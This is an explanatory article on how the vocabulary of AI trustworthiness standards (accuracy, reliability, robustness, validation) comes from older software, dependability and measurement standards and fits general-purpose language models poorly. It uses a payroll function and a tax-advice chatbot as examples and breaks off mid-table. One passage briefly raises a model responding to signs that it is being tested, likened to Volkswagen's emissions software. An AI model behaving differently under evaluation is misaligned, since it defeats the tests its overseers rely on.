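# How criteria inherited from older software and statistical standards misfit large model evaluation

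## What do older standards assume about the thing being tested?

A technical standard is a document that sets out an agreed way to make, describe or judge something, such as a screw thread or a laboratory test procedure. According to the entry *standard* (2013) in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's (IEC) online vocabulary, a recognised body approves the document by consensus, and it provides rules, guidelines or characteristics "for common and repeated use". Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but buyers and regulators rely heavily on them because they need a shared way to decide whether a product is good enough.

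Standards for artificial intelligence (AI) are recent, but much of their vocabulary is older. Engineers and statisticians settled the meanings of validation, accuracy, reliability, robustness and coverage long before large language models existed, through work on business software, electronic components and measuring instruments. How well these terms fit a learned model depends on what those engineers and statisticians could assume about the things they were testing.

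### Who writes standards, and how definitions travel

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a worldwide federation of national standards bodies. Its technical committees draft standards, and the national members vote on them. The IEC does similar work for electrical and electronic technology. The two share a committee for information technology, Joint Technical Committee 1 (JTC 1), whose subcommittee SC 42 covers AI. The governing boards of ISO and the IEC considered the proposal for SC 42 in November 2017, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1, and the subcommittee first met in April 2018. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, develops measurement methods and publishes voluntary guidance, including a framework for managing AI risk.

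ISO lists dozens of committees in liaison with SC 42, which lets them see its documents. They include SC 7 (software and systems engineering), IEC Technical Committee 56 (dependability) and ISO Technical Committee 69 (statistical methods), which cover the three older fields that most of the evaluation vocabulary comes from. SC 42 can see the documents of the software and statistics committees in return, but ISO does not list it as having access to those of the dependability committee.

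Committees tend to reuse a suitable definition where one exists. The draft vocabulary for software quality from ISO (2026), for example, takes "stakeholder" from ISO 9000, the general vocabulary of quality management, and replaces the words "a decision or activity" with "the target entity". The IEC took the definition of a standard given above from a 2004 guide. Copying helps people in different fields understand one another, but the copies can lag behind their sources. ISO's *Quality management* (2026), the fifth edition of ISO 9000, replaced the 2015 edition in May 2026 and modified some definitions, while the software draft, dated five months earlier, still cites the 2015 text. A committee that borrows a definition also borrows its first authors' assumptions about the thing they were testing, and may not have examined them.

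### Specification, verification and validation

A payroll function is a small piece of software that takes an employee's monthly pay and returns the tax to withhold. Under a simplified rule that exempts the first 1,000 and taxes the rest at 20%, it should return 400 for a salary of 3,000. A general-purpose model, by contrast, is a large learned model, such as a language model, that people can use for many tasks its developer did not list in advance. An employee might tell it about a bonus in March and two months of working from Portugal, and ask whether more tax is due.

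ISO 9000 defines a requirement broadly, as a need or expectation that is "stated, generally implied or obligatory" in the 2015 wording reproduced by the European Union Agency for Railways' *Requirement*. The agency's *Specification* defines a specification as a document stating requirements. Testers need a narrower kind of statement, one that says what a system must do precisely enough for them to judge whether a given output is right. The payroll rule qualifies because anyone can work out the 400 by hand. "Give accurate and helpful tax advice" also states a requirement, but a tester cannot tell from it whether an answer that never mentions Portuguese tax is wrong or merely short.

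Verification means confirming with objective evidence that an item fulfils its specified requirements. Electropedia's entry *verification* (2015) adds that software is verified at various stages of development, each time against the requirements specified at the beginning of that stage. Validation concerns the requirements for "a specific intended use or application" (European Union Agency for Railways, *Validation*). If the payroll function computes monthly tax perfectly but the company pays its staff weekly, it passes verification and fails validation. The developer has released the model for tax questions, poetry and computer code alike, so there is no specific intended use to validate it against until somebody picks one.

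### Three older traditions

Software engineers supplied the first body of vocabulary. Their main series of quality standards is called SQuaRE (Systems and software Quality Requirements and Evaluation). It centers on the quality model, a list of characteristics, such as reliability and security, that people use to specify and assess a product's quality. In the draft vocabulary, ISO defines quality as the degree to which a product satisfies "stated and implied needs", and pass/fail criteria as decision rules for acceptable and unacceptable test results. It defines quality in use separately, in terms of a specified context that includes particular users and their tasks, resources and environment. Someone evaluating the payroll function can specify all of this. The users are payroll clerks, the task recurs every month, and the right answer follows from the rule.

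Dependability engineering developed around equipment that breaks. In Electropedia, the IEC defines dependability as the ability to perform "as and when required", and leaves interested parties to specify the functions, timing and conditions. Electropedia's entry *reliability of an item* defines reliability, the best-known part of dependability, as an item's ability to do what is required without failing, over a stated period and in stated conditions. The entry *reliability* defines the corresponding quantity as the probability R(t1, t2) of performing as required from time t1 to time t2, usually assuming that the item works at the start. NAVSEA, the US Navy's command for ship systems, also stresses performance, time and operating conditions, and wants the performance criteria "clearly specified, described, or defined". In practice, engineers can only estimate the probability. NASA gives an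 example of 0.949, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.899 to 0.983.

Applying this to software takes a small adjustment, because code does not wear out. IEEE, the engineers' professional association, describes software failures as deterministic in origin but seemingly random in occurrence, because they depend on which inputs arrive. Suppose the payroll function fails every time the salary is exactly 1,000, and on no other input. Its failure rate at a company is the share of employees who earn exactly 1,000, which may be zero in one firm and a tenth in another. The code is identical in both, so a reliability figure for software means little without a description of how the software is used.

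The criteria of accuracy, repeatability and reproducibility come from measurement science and statistics. A laboratory that weighs a 100-gram reference piece several times might read 100.02, 99.98 and 100.01 grams. Accuracy is how close such readings are to the accepted value. Repeatability is how closely they agree with one another under the same conditions, and reproducibility is how closely they agree when the conditions change, for instance when a different laboratory does the weighing with its own equipment and staff. ISO notes that both repeatability and reproducibility can be expressed in terms of the dispersion of the results. Metrologists therefore expected a stable object and readings that varied by an amount they could estimate, which makes their tradition better suited to a language model than a software test that requires the same 400 every time.

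### How a language model answers, and how a benchmark scores it

A language model receives input text called a prompt. In a commercial service, the prompt usually contains the company's instructions as well as the user's question. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes a score for every token that could come next. A formula turns these scores into probabilities. A token i with score z(i) has probability exp(z(i)/T) divided by the sum of exp(z(j)/T) over all tokens j, where T is a setting called the temperature. If the only candidates are "yes" with score 2 and "no" with score 1, the probability of "yes" is 0.73 at T = 1, 0.88 at T = 0.5 and 0.62 at T = 2. The system then samples a token, meaning it draws one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

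Small chances of divergence add up over a long answer. If the most probable token had a 99% chance at each of 200 steps, a run (one attempt by the model at one question) would choose the most probable token at every step only about 13% of the time (0.99^200 ≈ 0.134). Two runs that differ in wording may still give the same advice, or they may disagree on something important, such as whether tax is due.

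Developers and outside evaluators compare models mostly through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A program checks multiple-choice answers against an answer key, while a person or a second model grades free-text answers. A model with 870 correct answers out of 1,000 has an accuracy of 87%. The evaluator gets this figure by following an evaluation protocol, which is the full test procedure, including the prompt format, the model settings, any tools the model can use and the number of runs. A benchmark on tax might ask which of four amounts a person earning 3,000 owes. That question has an answer key, and it is much more like a test of the payroll function than like the employee's question about Portugal.

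### Payroll and tax advice compared

A legislature wrote the requirement for the payroll function. The text may leave gaps, such as how to round half a cent or what to do with a negative correction, but a developer can find them and get a ruling. The advice has to satisfy several people at once. The employee wants a clear answer, the employer wants no liability, and a tax lawyer would want more facts before answering. NASA warns reliability engineers that one person's success may be another's failure, so it expects the customer to define the intended function. A general-purpose model has millions of customers, and they have not defined a common function.

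Repeating a test on the model may not produce the same output. The function returns 400 each time, but the model may mention Portuguese tax in one run and omit it in the next, even when nothing has changed.

The range of inputs differs even more. Monthly salaries from zero to 100,000, counted in cents, make about ten million cases, and a computer can try them all. A tester who knows the rule can expose the most likely mistakes with just a few values on either side of 1,000. A prompt of only 20 tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000, has 10^100 possible forms, most of them gibberish, and nobody has a list of the ones that aren't.

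Automated driving falls somewhere in between. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019) proposes specifying a driving model's test data in advance by describing the environment the model should expect. In its example, fine days make up 40% of the conditions, fine nights 30%, rainy days 20% and rainy nights 10%, and each combination can have its own required rate of telling pedestrians from vehicles. Such a table is conceivable because a car drives on roads. The employee's question about Portugal has no obvious place in a table like this, and the next prompt to the same model may have nothing to do with tax.

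A payroll test becomes outdated when the tax rate changes or a developer edits the code, and both events leave a dated record. A test of the model's advice also becomes outdated when the law changes, but the provider may also replace the model under the same product name, rewrite the instructions in the prompt or connect a search tool, and the employer may not hear about any of these changes. The questions people ask the model also change. Kuwajima and colleagues observed that data in operation tend to change over time and that performance deteriorates as they diverge from the test data.

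### The assumptions, and how far ordinary software meets them

The payroll function makes the old definitions easy to apply because it has properties that their authors could usually count on:

1. Requirements are specified. Verification compares an item with requirements that somebody has set down.
2. Use is bounded. Validation needs a specific intended use, and quality in use needs a specified context.
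3. Repeats agree, exactly in the case of most software tests, or within a known spread in the case of measurement.
4. Evaluators can count failures under stated conditions. They need a way to recognise a failure and a unit of exposure, such as hours of operation or payslips issued.
5. Test items represent use, so that a result on the sample supports a conclusion about the work to come.
6. The item stays the same after the test and behaves the same during it. The payroll function receives a salary and nothing else, so it has no means of distinguishing a test from payday. A language model's output depends on everything in the prompt, including any sign that the prompt comes from a test.

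Plenty of ordinary software lacks one or more of these properties. In introducing its draft revision of ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model for AI systems, ISO contrasts AI with conventional software on the grounds that AI does not always produce the same outputs for the same inputs and its behaviour can evolve. This contrast is too sharp if taken as a difference in kind. A program that runs several processes at once or queries a live database can also return different results for the same request, and automatic updates change conventional products every week. Nobody can list every use of a spreadsheet. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose engine software detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them, with no learned model involved.

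Much of this was already known when the software standards were written. In its SQuaRE vocabulary, ISO allows for implied needs that become evident only when a product is in use, and says that "testing cannot find all faults". Smith, the convenor of SC 42's working group on testing, says in the slides *AI and Quality* that AI has a lot in common with software and systems engineering. Smith also reports that engineers find it especially hard to talk with customers about requirements and about what counts as adequate, a problem that would be familiar to developers of conventional software such as payroll systems.

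The differences of degree are still large. When Kuwajima and colleagues compared machine-learning models with the SQuaRE quality model, they found that the lack of a requirements specification and the lack of robustness had the greatest impact on it. They were considering models with a single job, such as recognising pedestrians, and a general-purpose model is even further from having a specification. An evaluator can reduce some of the mismatch. If an employer limited its tax adviser to questions about its own payslips, kept it on one model version and ran every test question twenty times, the old criteria would fit the adviser much better than they fit the general-purpose model underneath. But the results would cover only payslips, and the adviser could no longer help the employee who worked from Portugal.

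## Which older standards do the terms of trustworthy AI come from?

When an ISO or IEC committee copies a definition from another standard, it adds a source note below with the older standard's number and any words the committee changed. ISO sells most of its standards, but its online terminology database is free, so anyone can look up the definitions and follow the notes from one document to the next. The notes for trustworthy AI terms lead back to standards on quality management, electrical engineering, information security, road maps and ceramic tiles.

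### The NIST framework

NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for organizations that develop or use AI. The chapter that defines the terms, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), has seven headings: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy; and fairness. NIST treats "valid and reliable" as a necessary condition and draws it as the base for the others. It cites international standards for terms under the first three headings and describes the other four in its own words.

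The definition of validation comes from ISO 9000:2015, the superseded edition of the quality management vocabulary. The definitions of accuracy, reliability, robustness and safety come from ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, a vocabulary of trustworthiness. (TS stands for technical specification, a document that ISO can publish before a subject is settled enough for a full standard.) NIST handled these sources a little loosely. It says the definition of reliability comes from "the same standard" as validation but then cites TS 5723, and it omits the opening words "measure of" when quoting the definition of accuracy.

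NIST's explanations matter more than these slips because they change what the terms require. NIST explains reliability as a goal of "overall correctness" in expected use, but the definition it quotes is about working for a stated time without failure. It treats robustness as another name for generalizability and extends it to uses "not initially anticipated". For accuracy, it says measurements should come with test sets that represent the expected conditions of use. An evaluator can try to build such a test set, but cannot draw a representative sample of uses that nobody has thought of. Evidence of accuracy in NIST's sense therefore leaves a large part of robustness untested.

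NIST is revising the framework. According to a notice at the top of *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House directed NIST in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. These changes would not affect the definitions of accuracy or reliability. NIST's project page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, still described the revision as under way in mid-2026, and NIST had released no new version by early December. The agency's topic page for AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), still listed the framework under its original name after an edit on 30 September 2026.

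### The sources behind TS 5723

ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (TS 5723, 2022) covers information technology as a whole, with AI as one example alongside big data and the Internet of Things. It defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". It takes its definitions of the characteristics that make up trustworthiness from the existing vocabulary databases of ISO and the IEC. Where a word had several definitions, "those that best fit the current context of trustworthiness have been selected". For some words it keeps more than one, each marked for a different field.

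The result is 21 definitions of 16 terms. Five of the definitions come from ISO/IEC 27000, the vocabulary of information security. The definition of transparency as clear presentation of information comes from a standard on the carbon footprint of printed matter (ISO 16759), and one of the two definitions of resilience comes from a standard on sustainable buildings (ISO 15392). The drafters do not explain their individual choices, so a reader cannot tell which definitions they passed over. They also considerably widened an older definition of privacy by cutting a clause that had limited it to intrusions caused by undue or illegal gathering and use of personal data.

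The term "accuracy" comes from ISO 17572-1. This standard, part of ISO's *Intelligent transport systems (ITS)* series (2022), sets requirements for location references, which are labels that identify places on a map. Suppose a traffic center reports an accident on an exit ramp to drivers whose navigation systems use maps from different vendors. The center encodes the ramp as a label, and each navigation system must find that ramp in its own database. This works only if the databases match the actual roads closely enough. If a database records a junction 4 metres east of its surveyed position, the record is off by 4 metres, and everyone involved accepts the survey as the reference.

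The transport committee cites no source for its definition of accuracy, so the citations end there, although the wording may be older. A road-map standard is a curious source for the definition, given that ISO has a statistical standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, ISO 5725. The road-map standard also defines precision, as the agreement between repeated measurements of the same or similar objects. The characteristics in TS 5723 include accuracy but not precision, and NIST's chapter on trustworthiness doesn't define precision either. Someone evaluating a language model needs both, because the model's answers differ from run to run.

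TS 5723 has two entries for reliability. One, from information security, is "property of consistent intended behaviour and results". The other, which NIST chose, comes from IEC 60050-192, the dependability part of Electropedia. In notes to this second entry, ISO/IEC asks users to state the unit of the time interval, such as calendar time, operating cycles or distance run, and includes stress levels and maintenance among the relevant conditions. NIST leaves out these notes, which suit equipment such as pumps. The information security definition would have been easier to apply to a language model because it mentions neither time nor failure, but it is also much vaguer, and no one could calculate a probability from it.

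The definition of safety changed twice. It comes from ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, a standard on software life cycle processes, which defines safety as an "expectation that a system" will not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. TS 5723 changed the expectation to a "property of a system", and NIST changed the property to advice about what AI systems should not do. The change from expectation to property made the definition stricter, perhaps unintentionally. People can have better or worse grounds for expecting a system to be safe, but a single dangerous state under the defined conditions is enough to show that it lacks the property of safety. All three versions include the phrase "under defined conditions", so someone still has to define those conditions.

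Robustness and controllability are the only characteristics in TS 5723 that come from an AI document. In ISO/IEC 22989, the AI vocabulary, a robust system maintains its level of performance under "any" circumstances. TS 5723 changes this to "a variety of" circumstances. The change is understandable, because no finite number of tests can establish robustness in all circumstances, and a single drop in performance refutes it. But the new wording is weak, since a system can meet it by maintaining its performance in only two circumstances. No test can show whether a system is robust in this weaker sense until an evaluator lists the circumstances.

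Usability comes from ISO 9241-11, an ergonomics standard whose first edition dealt with office work at display terminals. NIST does not use the term as a heading, but the definition is instructive because it explicitly requires "specified users", "specified goals" and "a specified context of use". According to a note in the standard, which TS 5723 reproduces, "specified" refers to the combination for which someone is considering usability. The evaluator may choose the combination but must specify one.

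### From software quality to AI quality

The SQuaRE quality model descends from ISO/IEC 9126, which ISO and the IEC first published in 1991. That standard listed six characteristics of good software: functionality, reliability, usability, efficiency, maintainability and portability. Its successor, ISO/IEC 25010, had eight in 2011, with security and compatibility as characteristics in their own right. The 2023 edition has nine. According to LLM-Coding's *ISO/IEC 25010*, a reference page for programmers, safety is the new one, usability became interaction capability, and portability became flexibility. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 25002 (ISO/IEC, 2024), sets out the general structure of such models and how they relate to requirements and measurement.

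SC 42, the AI subcommittee, extended this model to AI in ISO/IEC 25059. The first edition, ISO/IEC's *Software engineering* (2023), appeared in June 2023 and builds on the 2011 edition of 25010, which ISO withdrew and replaced later that year. Europe's current quality model for AI, ISO/IEC's *Software engineering* (2024), still extends the withdrawn edition because the European standards body CEN adopted 25059 without modification. CEN gave its national members until February 2025 to withdraw any conflicting standards.

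A second edition will fix this. Its draft, CEN's *Software engineering* (2025), follows the 2023 version of 25010 and adds six sub-characteristics to it. arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a page from a project on documenting software architecture, shows where each one belongs:

- Functional adaptability, under functional suitability, is how accurately a system can take information from data or from its earlier actions and use it in later predictions.
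- Environmental sustainability comes under performance efficiency. The first edition had the other five additions but not this one.
- User controllability, under interaction capability, is how far a user can intervene appropriately and in time.
- Transparency, also under interaction capability, is how far the people concerned receive appropriate information about the system.
- Robustness, under reliability, is how far a system can maintain its level of functional correctness "under any circumstances".
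- Intervenability, under security, is how far an operator can intervene in time to prevent harm.

The draft also modifies the entry for functional correctness, adding a note that AI systems do not usually achieve it in all observed circumstances. That leaves 39 of the 46 sub-characteristics in the AI quality model unchanged from 25010, and CEN requires readers to interpret these according to that standard.

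Five of the six additions have no source note, which suggests that SC 42 wrote them for AI. The exception, environmental sustainability, takes its definition from ISO 17889-1, a specification for ceramic tiles, with only "generation" changed to "generations". The draft also misplaces a note about social sustainability and "design of the physical realm", putting it under the verb "control" instead of the entry before it. The definition of robustness keeps the word "any", which TS 5723 had weakened in 2022. An evaluator who works with both NIST's framework and the new 25059 will therefore have two definitions of robustness, one far more demanding than the other.

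SC 42 knows that the older model has limits. The introduction to the first edition cites a technical report, TR 24028, for the view that existing work does not sufficiently address the "data-driven unpredictable nature of AI systems". The new draft calls this "widely recognized" and no longer names the report. It also strengthens a quotation about whether conventional software testing can measure a system's ability to achieve the desired result, changing "may not always be measurable" to "[cannot] always be measurable". Both editions respond by extending the software model, without revisiting the characteristics they inherit.

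ISO has not yet published the second edition. National members voted on the draft from 18 December 2025 to 12 March 2026, and ISO/IEC's product page, *Software engineering*, still listed it as under development in June. A draft needs approval from at least 75% of voting members, and a final draft must then pass by the same margin (ISO, 2026). By September 2026, arc42 listed a final draft as the upcoming replacement for the 2023 edition. CEN gives 18 July 2027 as the publication date. The companion document that contains the measures, ISO/IEC TS 25058, is also under revision, according to ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering*.

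### From software testing to AI testing

The testing vocabulary has a shorter history. ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 is a general series of software testing standards that covers concepts, processes, documentation and techniques. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), published in November as TS 42119-2, explains how to apply the series to AI. SC 42 wrote it jointly with SC 7, the software engineering subcommittee. It requires that testing of AI systems "be performed in accordance with" the process standard of the older series.

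The two subcommittees are more confident about the older material than SC 42 is in 25059, and say in their introduction that the software testing concepts of 29119 "can be applied to any AI system". This conflicts with the doubts in 25059 less than it may seem to, because a process standard requires an organization to plan its tests, run them and document the results, and an organization can do all of that with a chatbot. Whether the results mean anything depends more on the criteria than on the process, and for AI models the subcommittees add their own test types and coverage measures.

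TS 42119-2 uses mostly old terms for testing and mostly new ones for the thing under test. Of its 46 definitions, 27 come from the AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, and they mostly name what the tester is dealing with, such as a neural network, a parameter or training data. Seven come from 29119, including the definitions of testing, test level and test design technique. Validation and verification come from ISO/IEC 25000, the SQuaRE guide.

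The two vocabularies use "validation" differently. ISO/IEC defines it in the usual way, in terms of a specific intended use. The next entry, "validation data", comes from the AI vocabulary and means data for comparing candidate models. A developer who trains five versions of a model and keeps the one that scores best on such data has used validation data correctly, but may not have considered any intended use. If the developer then reports that it "validated" the model, a buyer who knows only ISO 9000 will take this as a much stronger claim.

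### Where twelve terms come from

For each term, the table shows the kind of object an earlier committee defined it for. The last column gives an assumption that an evaluator accepts by using the committee's wording.

| Term | Wording in the AI document | Immediate source | Original object | Assumption carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | NIST: closeness of results to "true values or the values accepted as being true" | TS 5723, from ISO 17572-1 | Road-map databases | Each result has a true or accepted value |
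| Reliability | NIST: ability "to perform as required, without failure", for a given time under given conditions | TS 5723, from IEC 60050-192 | Technical equipment | Someone has stated the required performance and can recognise a failure |
| Robustness | NIST: maintaining performance "under a variety of circumstances" | TS 5723, from ISO/IEC 22989 | AI systems (written for AI) | Performance is measurable in each circumstance |
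| Safety | NIST: no danger to life, health, property or environment "under defined conditions" | TS 5723, from ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207 | Software and its life cycle | Someone has defined the conditions |
| Validation | NIST: confirming the requirements for "a specific intended use or application" | ISO 9000:2015 | Any product or service | There is a specific intended use |
| Usability | ISO/IEC: use by "specified users to achieve specified goals" | ISO 9241-11 | Office work at display terminals | Someone has chosen the users, goals and context |
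| Functional adaptability | CEN: using acquired information "in future predictions" | None | AI systems (written for AI) | The system can change its behaviour after release |
| Intervenability | CEN: operator can intervene "to prevent harm or hazard" | None | AI systems (written for AI) | An operator notices the problem in time |
| Transparency | CEN: communicating "appropriate information about the AI system" | None | AI systems (written for AI) | Someone can say what each stakeholder needs to know |
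| Environmental sustainability | CEN: maintaining the ecosystem "for the present and future generations" | ISO 17889-1 | Ceramic tiles | Effects on the ecosystem are traceable to the product |
| Test design technique | ISO/IEC: procedure to "identify test coverage items" and derive test cases | ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-1 | Software | The program or its inputs divide into items that a tester can list |
| Concept drift | ISO/IEC: changing input data that lead to "decreased model performance" | None | AI models (written for AI) | Someone measures inputs and performance after release |

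User controllability, the remaining addition in 25059, was also written for AI. It resembles intervenability, except that the person intervening is a user and can do so even when there is no hazard.

### What a term's origin can and cannot prove

The origin of some terms in work on road maps and tiles does not make the vocabulary of trustworthy AI unfit for its purpose. Judging an idea by where it came from is the genetic fallacy. The definition of accuracy does not mention roads, so a chemist could use it, as could someone scoring a benchmark on which each question has one correct answer.

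The source notes document how a definition reached NIST's framework, but they are poor evidence of what a developer means by "accuracy" in a table of benchmark results. Machine learning researchers were reporting accuracy as the share of correct answers long before TS 5723 existed, and they did not adopt this usage from a transport committee.

Sharing a vocabulary has advantages. TS 5723 was written so that people could judge whether a product meets their expectations, which is easier if the seller, the buyer and the auditor use the same words. A hospital that buys both infusion pumps and a chatbot can ask both suppliers for evidence of reliability in the same form. Established terms also give evaluators access to established methods. Dependability engineers have spent decades working out how to estimate a failure probability from limited data, and an evaluator who invented a new word for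 reliability would probably have to rediscover much of this.

Definitions written for AI can also be poor. SC 42 wrote its definition of "robustness" for AI, and it needed weakening almost at once. The definition of concept drift in TS 42119-2 has no older source either. It describes a change in the input data, which many machine learning researchers would call data drift. They would keep "concept drift" for a change in the relation between the inputs and the right answers. The definition covers the case where more employees begin to ask the tax adviser about foreign income. It doesn't cover a change in the tax rate, which changes the right answers even if the questions stay the same.

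A better test is whether the conditions that gave a term its meaning still hold. Most of the inherited definitions contain blanks, such as "as required", "given conditions" or "specified users". These were routine to fill in the fields the definitions came from. For example, reliability testers can look up a pump's flow rate, service life and operating temperature on its data sheet. A committee that copies such a definition for AI also copies its blanks, but a general-purpose model has no equivalent data sheet to fill them with details such as how often it may be wrong about Portuguese tax.

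Someone who defends the old terms can answer that a general definition is meant to leave blanks. An evaluator can fill them in for a language model, and the note on usability roughly describes how to do this, by choosing one combination of users, goals and context and reporting on that. This is a good answer. For the employer's adviser on payslips, the users are staff, the required performance is an answer that agrees with the payroll records, and the interval might be a month or 10,000 questions. Reliability in the IEC's sense then has a definite meaning, even for a language model. The same answer rules out many common statements. Calling a model or a pump "reliable" without giving an interval, conditions or required performance does not meet the IEC's definition.

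Accuracy poses a deeper problem, because some tasks have no accepted true value to compare an output with. Surveyors who doubt the record of a junction can measure it again. A tax benchmark at least has an answer key that fixes which answers are accepted. Even so, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 defines "ground truth" as the value attached to an item of labelled data and adds that the term does not imply that this value always matches the real world. When the employee asks whether to report the months in Portugal now or wait for the annual return, two competent tax advisers may disagree, and more measurement will not settle the question. TS 5723 rewrites parts of the definitions of safety, privacy and robustness but copies the road map's definition of accuracy word for word, including "the values accepted as being true". Under that definition, the accuracy of an answer to the employee depends heavily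 on who decides which values to accept.

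## How can a model be tested without a complete specification?

Testers need a way to tell right outputs from wrong ones, called a test oracle. It can be a formula, an answer key, a person or another program. LIMSWiki's *Software testing* also lists contracts, comparable products, past versions of the product, users' expectations and applicable laws. The payroll function has a good oracle because anyone can check its output with the tax rule and a calculator. For the question about the bonus and the months in Portugal, a tester could consult the law, a tax accountant or last year's version of the model, and might get three different answers.

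### From requirement to verdict

In specification-based testing, the tester starts from a requirement, such as a payroll rule that taxes income above 1,000 at 20%. The tester picks an input, say 3,000, works out that the output should be 400, and only then runs the program and compares the results. If the tester instead ran the program first and recorded its output as the expected result, the program would pass even if it were wrong.

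*Correctness*, a UC Irvine software engineering lecture slide, gives two conditions for calling software functionally correct. A specification must be available, and it must be possible to determine unambiguously whether the software meets it.

A learned model usually fails the first condition. Siebert, Joeckel and colleagues (2020) write in *Towards Guidelines for Assessing Qualities of Machine Learning Systems* that the relationship between a model's input and its outcome is "only defined for a subset of the data". For a language model, that subset is tiny compared with what people ask. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, then adjust it using sample answers and ratings of its own answers. Nobody writes down what the model should tell an employee who worked from Portugal for two months, so its answer depends on how training generalizes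 from other examples.

How much a tester can do then depends on the ground truth, the values people have labelled as correct for particular inputs. Where ground truth is complete, Siebert and colleagues say, an oracle exists and the measurement is mostly as good as the oracle. Where it is partial, the tester has to examine how well the labelled data represent the rest. Where there is none, the result depends heavily on assumptions made in training and evaluation. A general-purpose model can be given tasks of all three kinds, such as adding up a sum, answering a question from a tax exam whose answer key may contain errors, and writing a poem.

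SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee for AI standards, warns in a draft on verification and validation (TS 42119-3) that when a system's environment changes, "it can be difficult to know the expected result of a test beforehand". Its example is self-driving cars, which developers tested among human drivers but which will increasingly meet one another. ISO referred the final draft back to the committee in October 2025.

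### Functional correctness when errors are expected

In the SQuaRE quality model, functional correctness is the characteristic closest to what most people mean by "it works". A draft of ISO/IEC 25023, *Systems and software engineering — Systems and software Quality Requirements and Evaluation (SQuaRE)* (2026), gives its formula as X = 1 − A/B, where A is the number of incorrect functions and B is the number of functions considered. If a payroll product has 40 functions and one of them gives wrong results, X is 0.975. A separate measure, functional accuracy, applies the same formula to a single function, counting test cases instead of functions. In the draft's example, an image classifier that gets 10 of 100 images wrong scores 0.9.

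ISO/IEC 25059 keeps functional correctness but concedes that AI systems do not usually provide it in all observed circumstances. CEN's draft of the second edition retains this caveat. The draft of the first edition, ISO/IEC's *Software engineering — Systems and software Quality Requirements and Evaluation (SQuaRE)* (2022), explained that "a certain error rate is expected in their outputs". Its note added that evaluators therefore need to measure correctness and incorrectness carefully. The corresponding note in the new draft omits this advice.

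The new AI draft also has a problem with its source. It cites the 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 25010 and defines functional correctness as providing "the correct results with the needed degree of precision". The 2022 draft used the same wording but cited the 2011 edition. The reference page *Functional Suitability* and the 25023 draft both refer instead to accurate results "when used by intended users". An evaluator has to find out how much precision someone needs under the older wording, or who the intended users are under the newer one, and neither is easy to establish for a general-purpose model.

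The concession is less radical than it sounds, because functional correctness was already a matter of degree, and a payroll product could score 0.975. A payroll developer would respond to that score by finding the faulty function and repairing it. The developer of a learned model expects some errors to remain after every repair, so someone has to decide how many errors are acceptable, and of what kind.

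Suppose the employer's tax adviser gives acceptable answers to 87 of 100 test questions. It passes if the employer requires 80% and fails if the employer requires 95%. If the employer has set no requirement, the tester can report 0.87 but has no basis for calling it a pass, and anyone who picks the threshold afterwards can get either result. The ISO/IEC 25023 draft sets no pass levels because they depend on the product and its users. It does say that values above 0.9 generally indicate high accuracy, "depending on context". Context matters here because one of the 13 unacceptable answers might only be poorly phrased, while another might tell an employee to ignore a tax bill.

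An employer can set a threshold without a full specification. Siebert and colleagues describe a system at Fujitsu that sorts purchase requests for the accounting department, a job people used to do. Fujitsu wanted to cut costs while keeping accuracy comparable to its staff's, and it retrained the model when a monitoring system detected too many errors. An employer could similarly give the 100 questions to human tax advisers and require the model to do at least as well, though someone would still have to grade both sets of answers.

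The correctness formula is harder to apply to a model than to payroll software. Kuwajima and colleagues checked 366 elements of the SQuaRE measures against four characteristics of learned models, such as the lack of a requirements specification. They found a problem in only 20 of the 1,464 combinations, but these affected both A and B in the formula. They point out that even "detect pedestrians" could count as one function or many, because pedestrians vary so much. "Answer questions" is far broader. In practice, evaluators avoid the difficulty by counting test questions, so X is the same as benchmark accuracy and whoever chose the questions determines B.

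Their count also supports the old criteria, since none of the 29 elements for performance efficiency had a problem. A tester can measure a chatbot's response time the same way as a payroll system's.

### What TS 42119-2 requires

The main requirement in ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025), ties AI testing to the process standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-2, *Software and systems engineering — Software testing* (2021). That standard describes how to govern, manage and carry out testing in any organization and with any software development method. ISO/IEC also requires organizations to document AI testing according to 29119-3 and to determine appropriate ways to treat the risks they identify.

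Under this approach, the organization first lists what could go wrong. It then estimates the likelihood and consequences of each risk, ranks the risks and chooses a treatment. An employer might identify wrong advice about foreign work as a risk and add fifty questions on the topic to its tests. But ISO/IEC also lists accepting the risk, transferring it and preparing a contingency plan as possible treatments. An employer that recorded a reasoned decision to accept the risk could apparently comply without testing the model on foreign work at all.

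TS 42119-2 adds two levels of testing to those used for conventional software. Data quality testing examines the data used to build the model. Model testing checks that the model "performs acceptably within the intended context of use". For this, the organization has to specify the intended use and a threshold for acceptable performance.

The process requirements suit a language model well enough, but the techniques for designing tests suit it less well. They come from another part of the series, 29119-4. ISO/IEC says testers can use that part but does not list it among the documents whose content is required.

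### Three techniques on a small program

Suppose the legislature adds a flat charge of 50 for monthly salaries of 5,000 or more. The developer updates the payroll function but makes a common mistake, applying the charge only to salaries *above* 5,000.

Equivalence partitioning divides inputs into classes whose members the program should treat alike, so the tester can try one value from each. The tax rule gives three classes of valid salary: up to 1,000, above 1,000 but below 5,000, and 5,000 or more. Boundary value analysis adds values on either side of each dividing line, where programmers often confuse "above" with "at least".

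| Salary | Correct tax | Faulty program returns | Reason for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 0 | Lowest class |
| 3,000 | 400 | 400 | Middle class |
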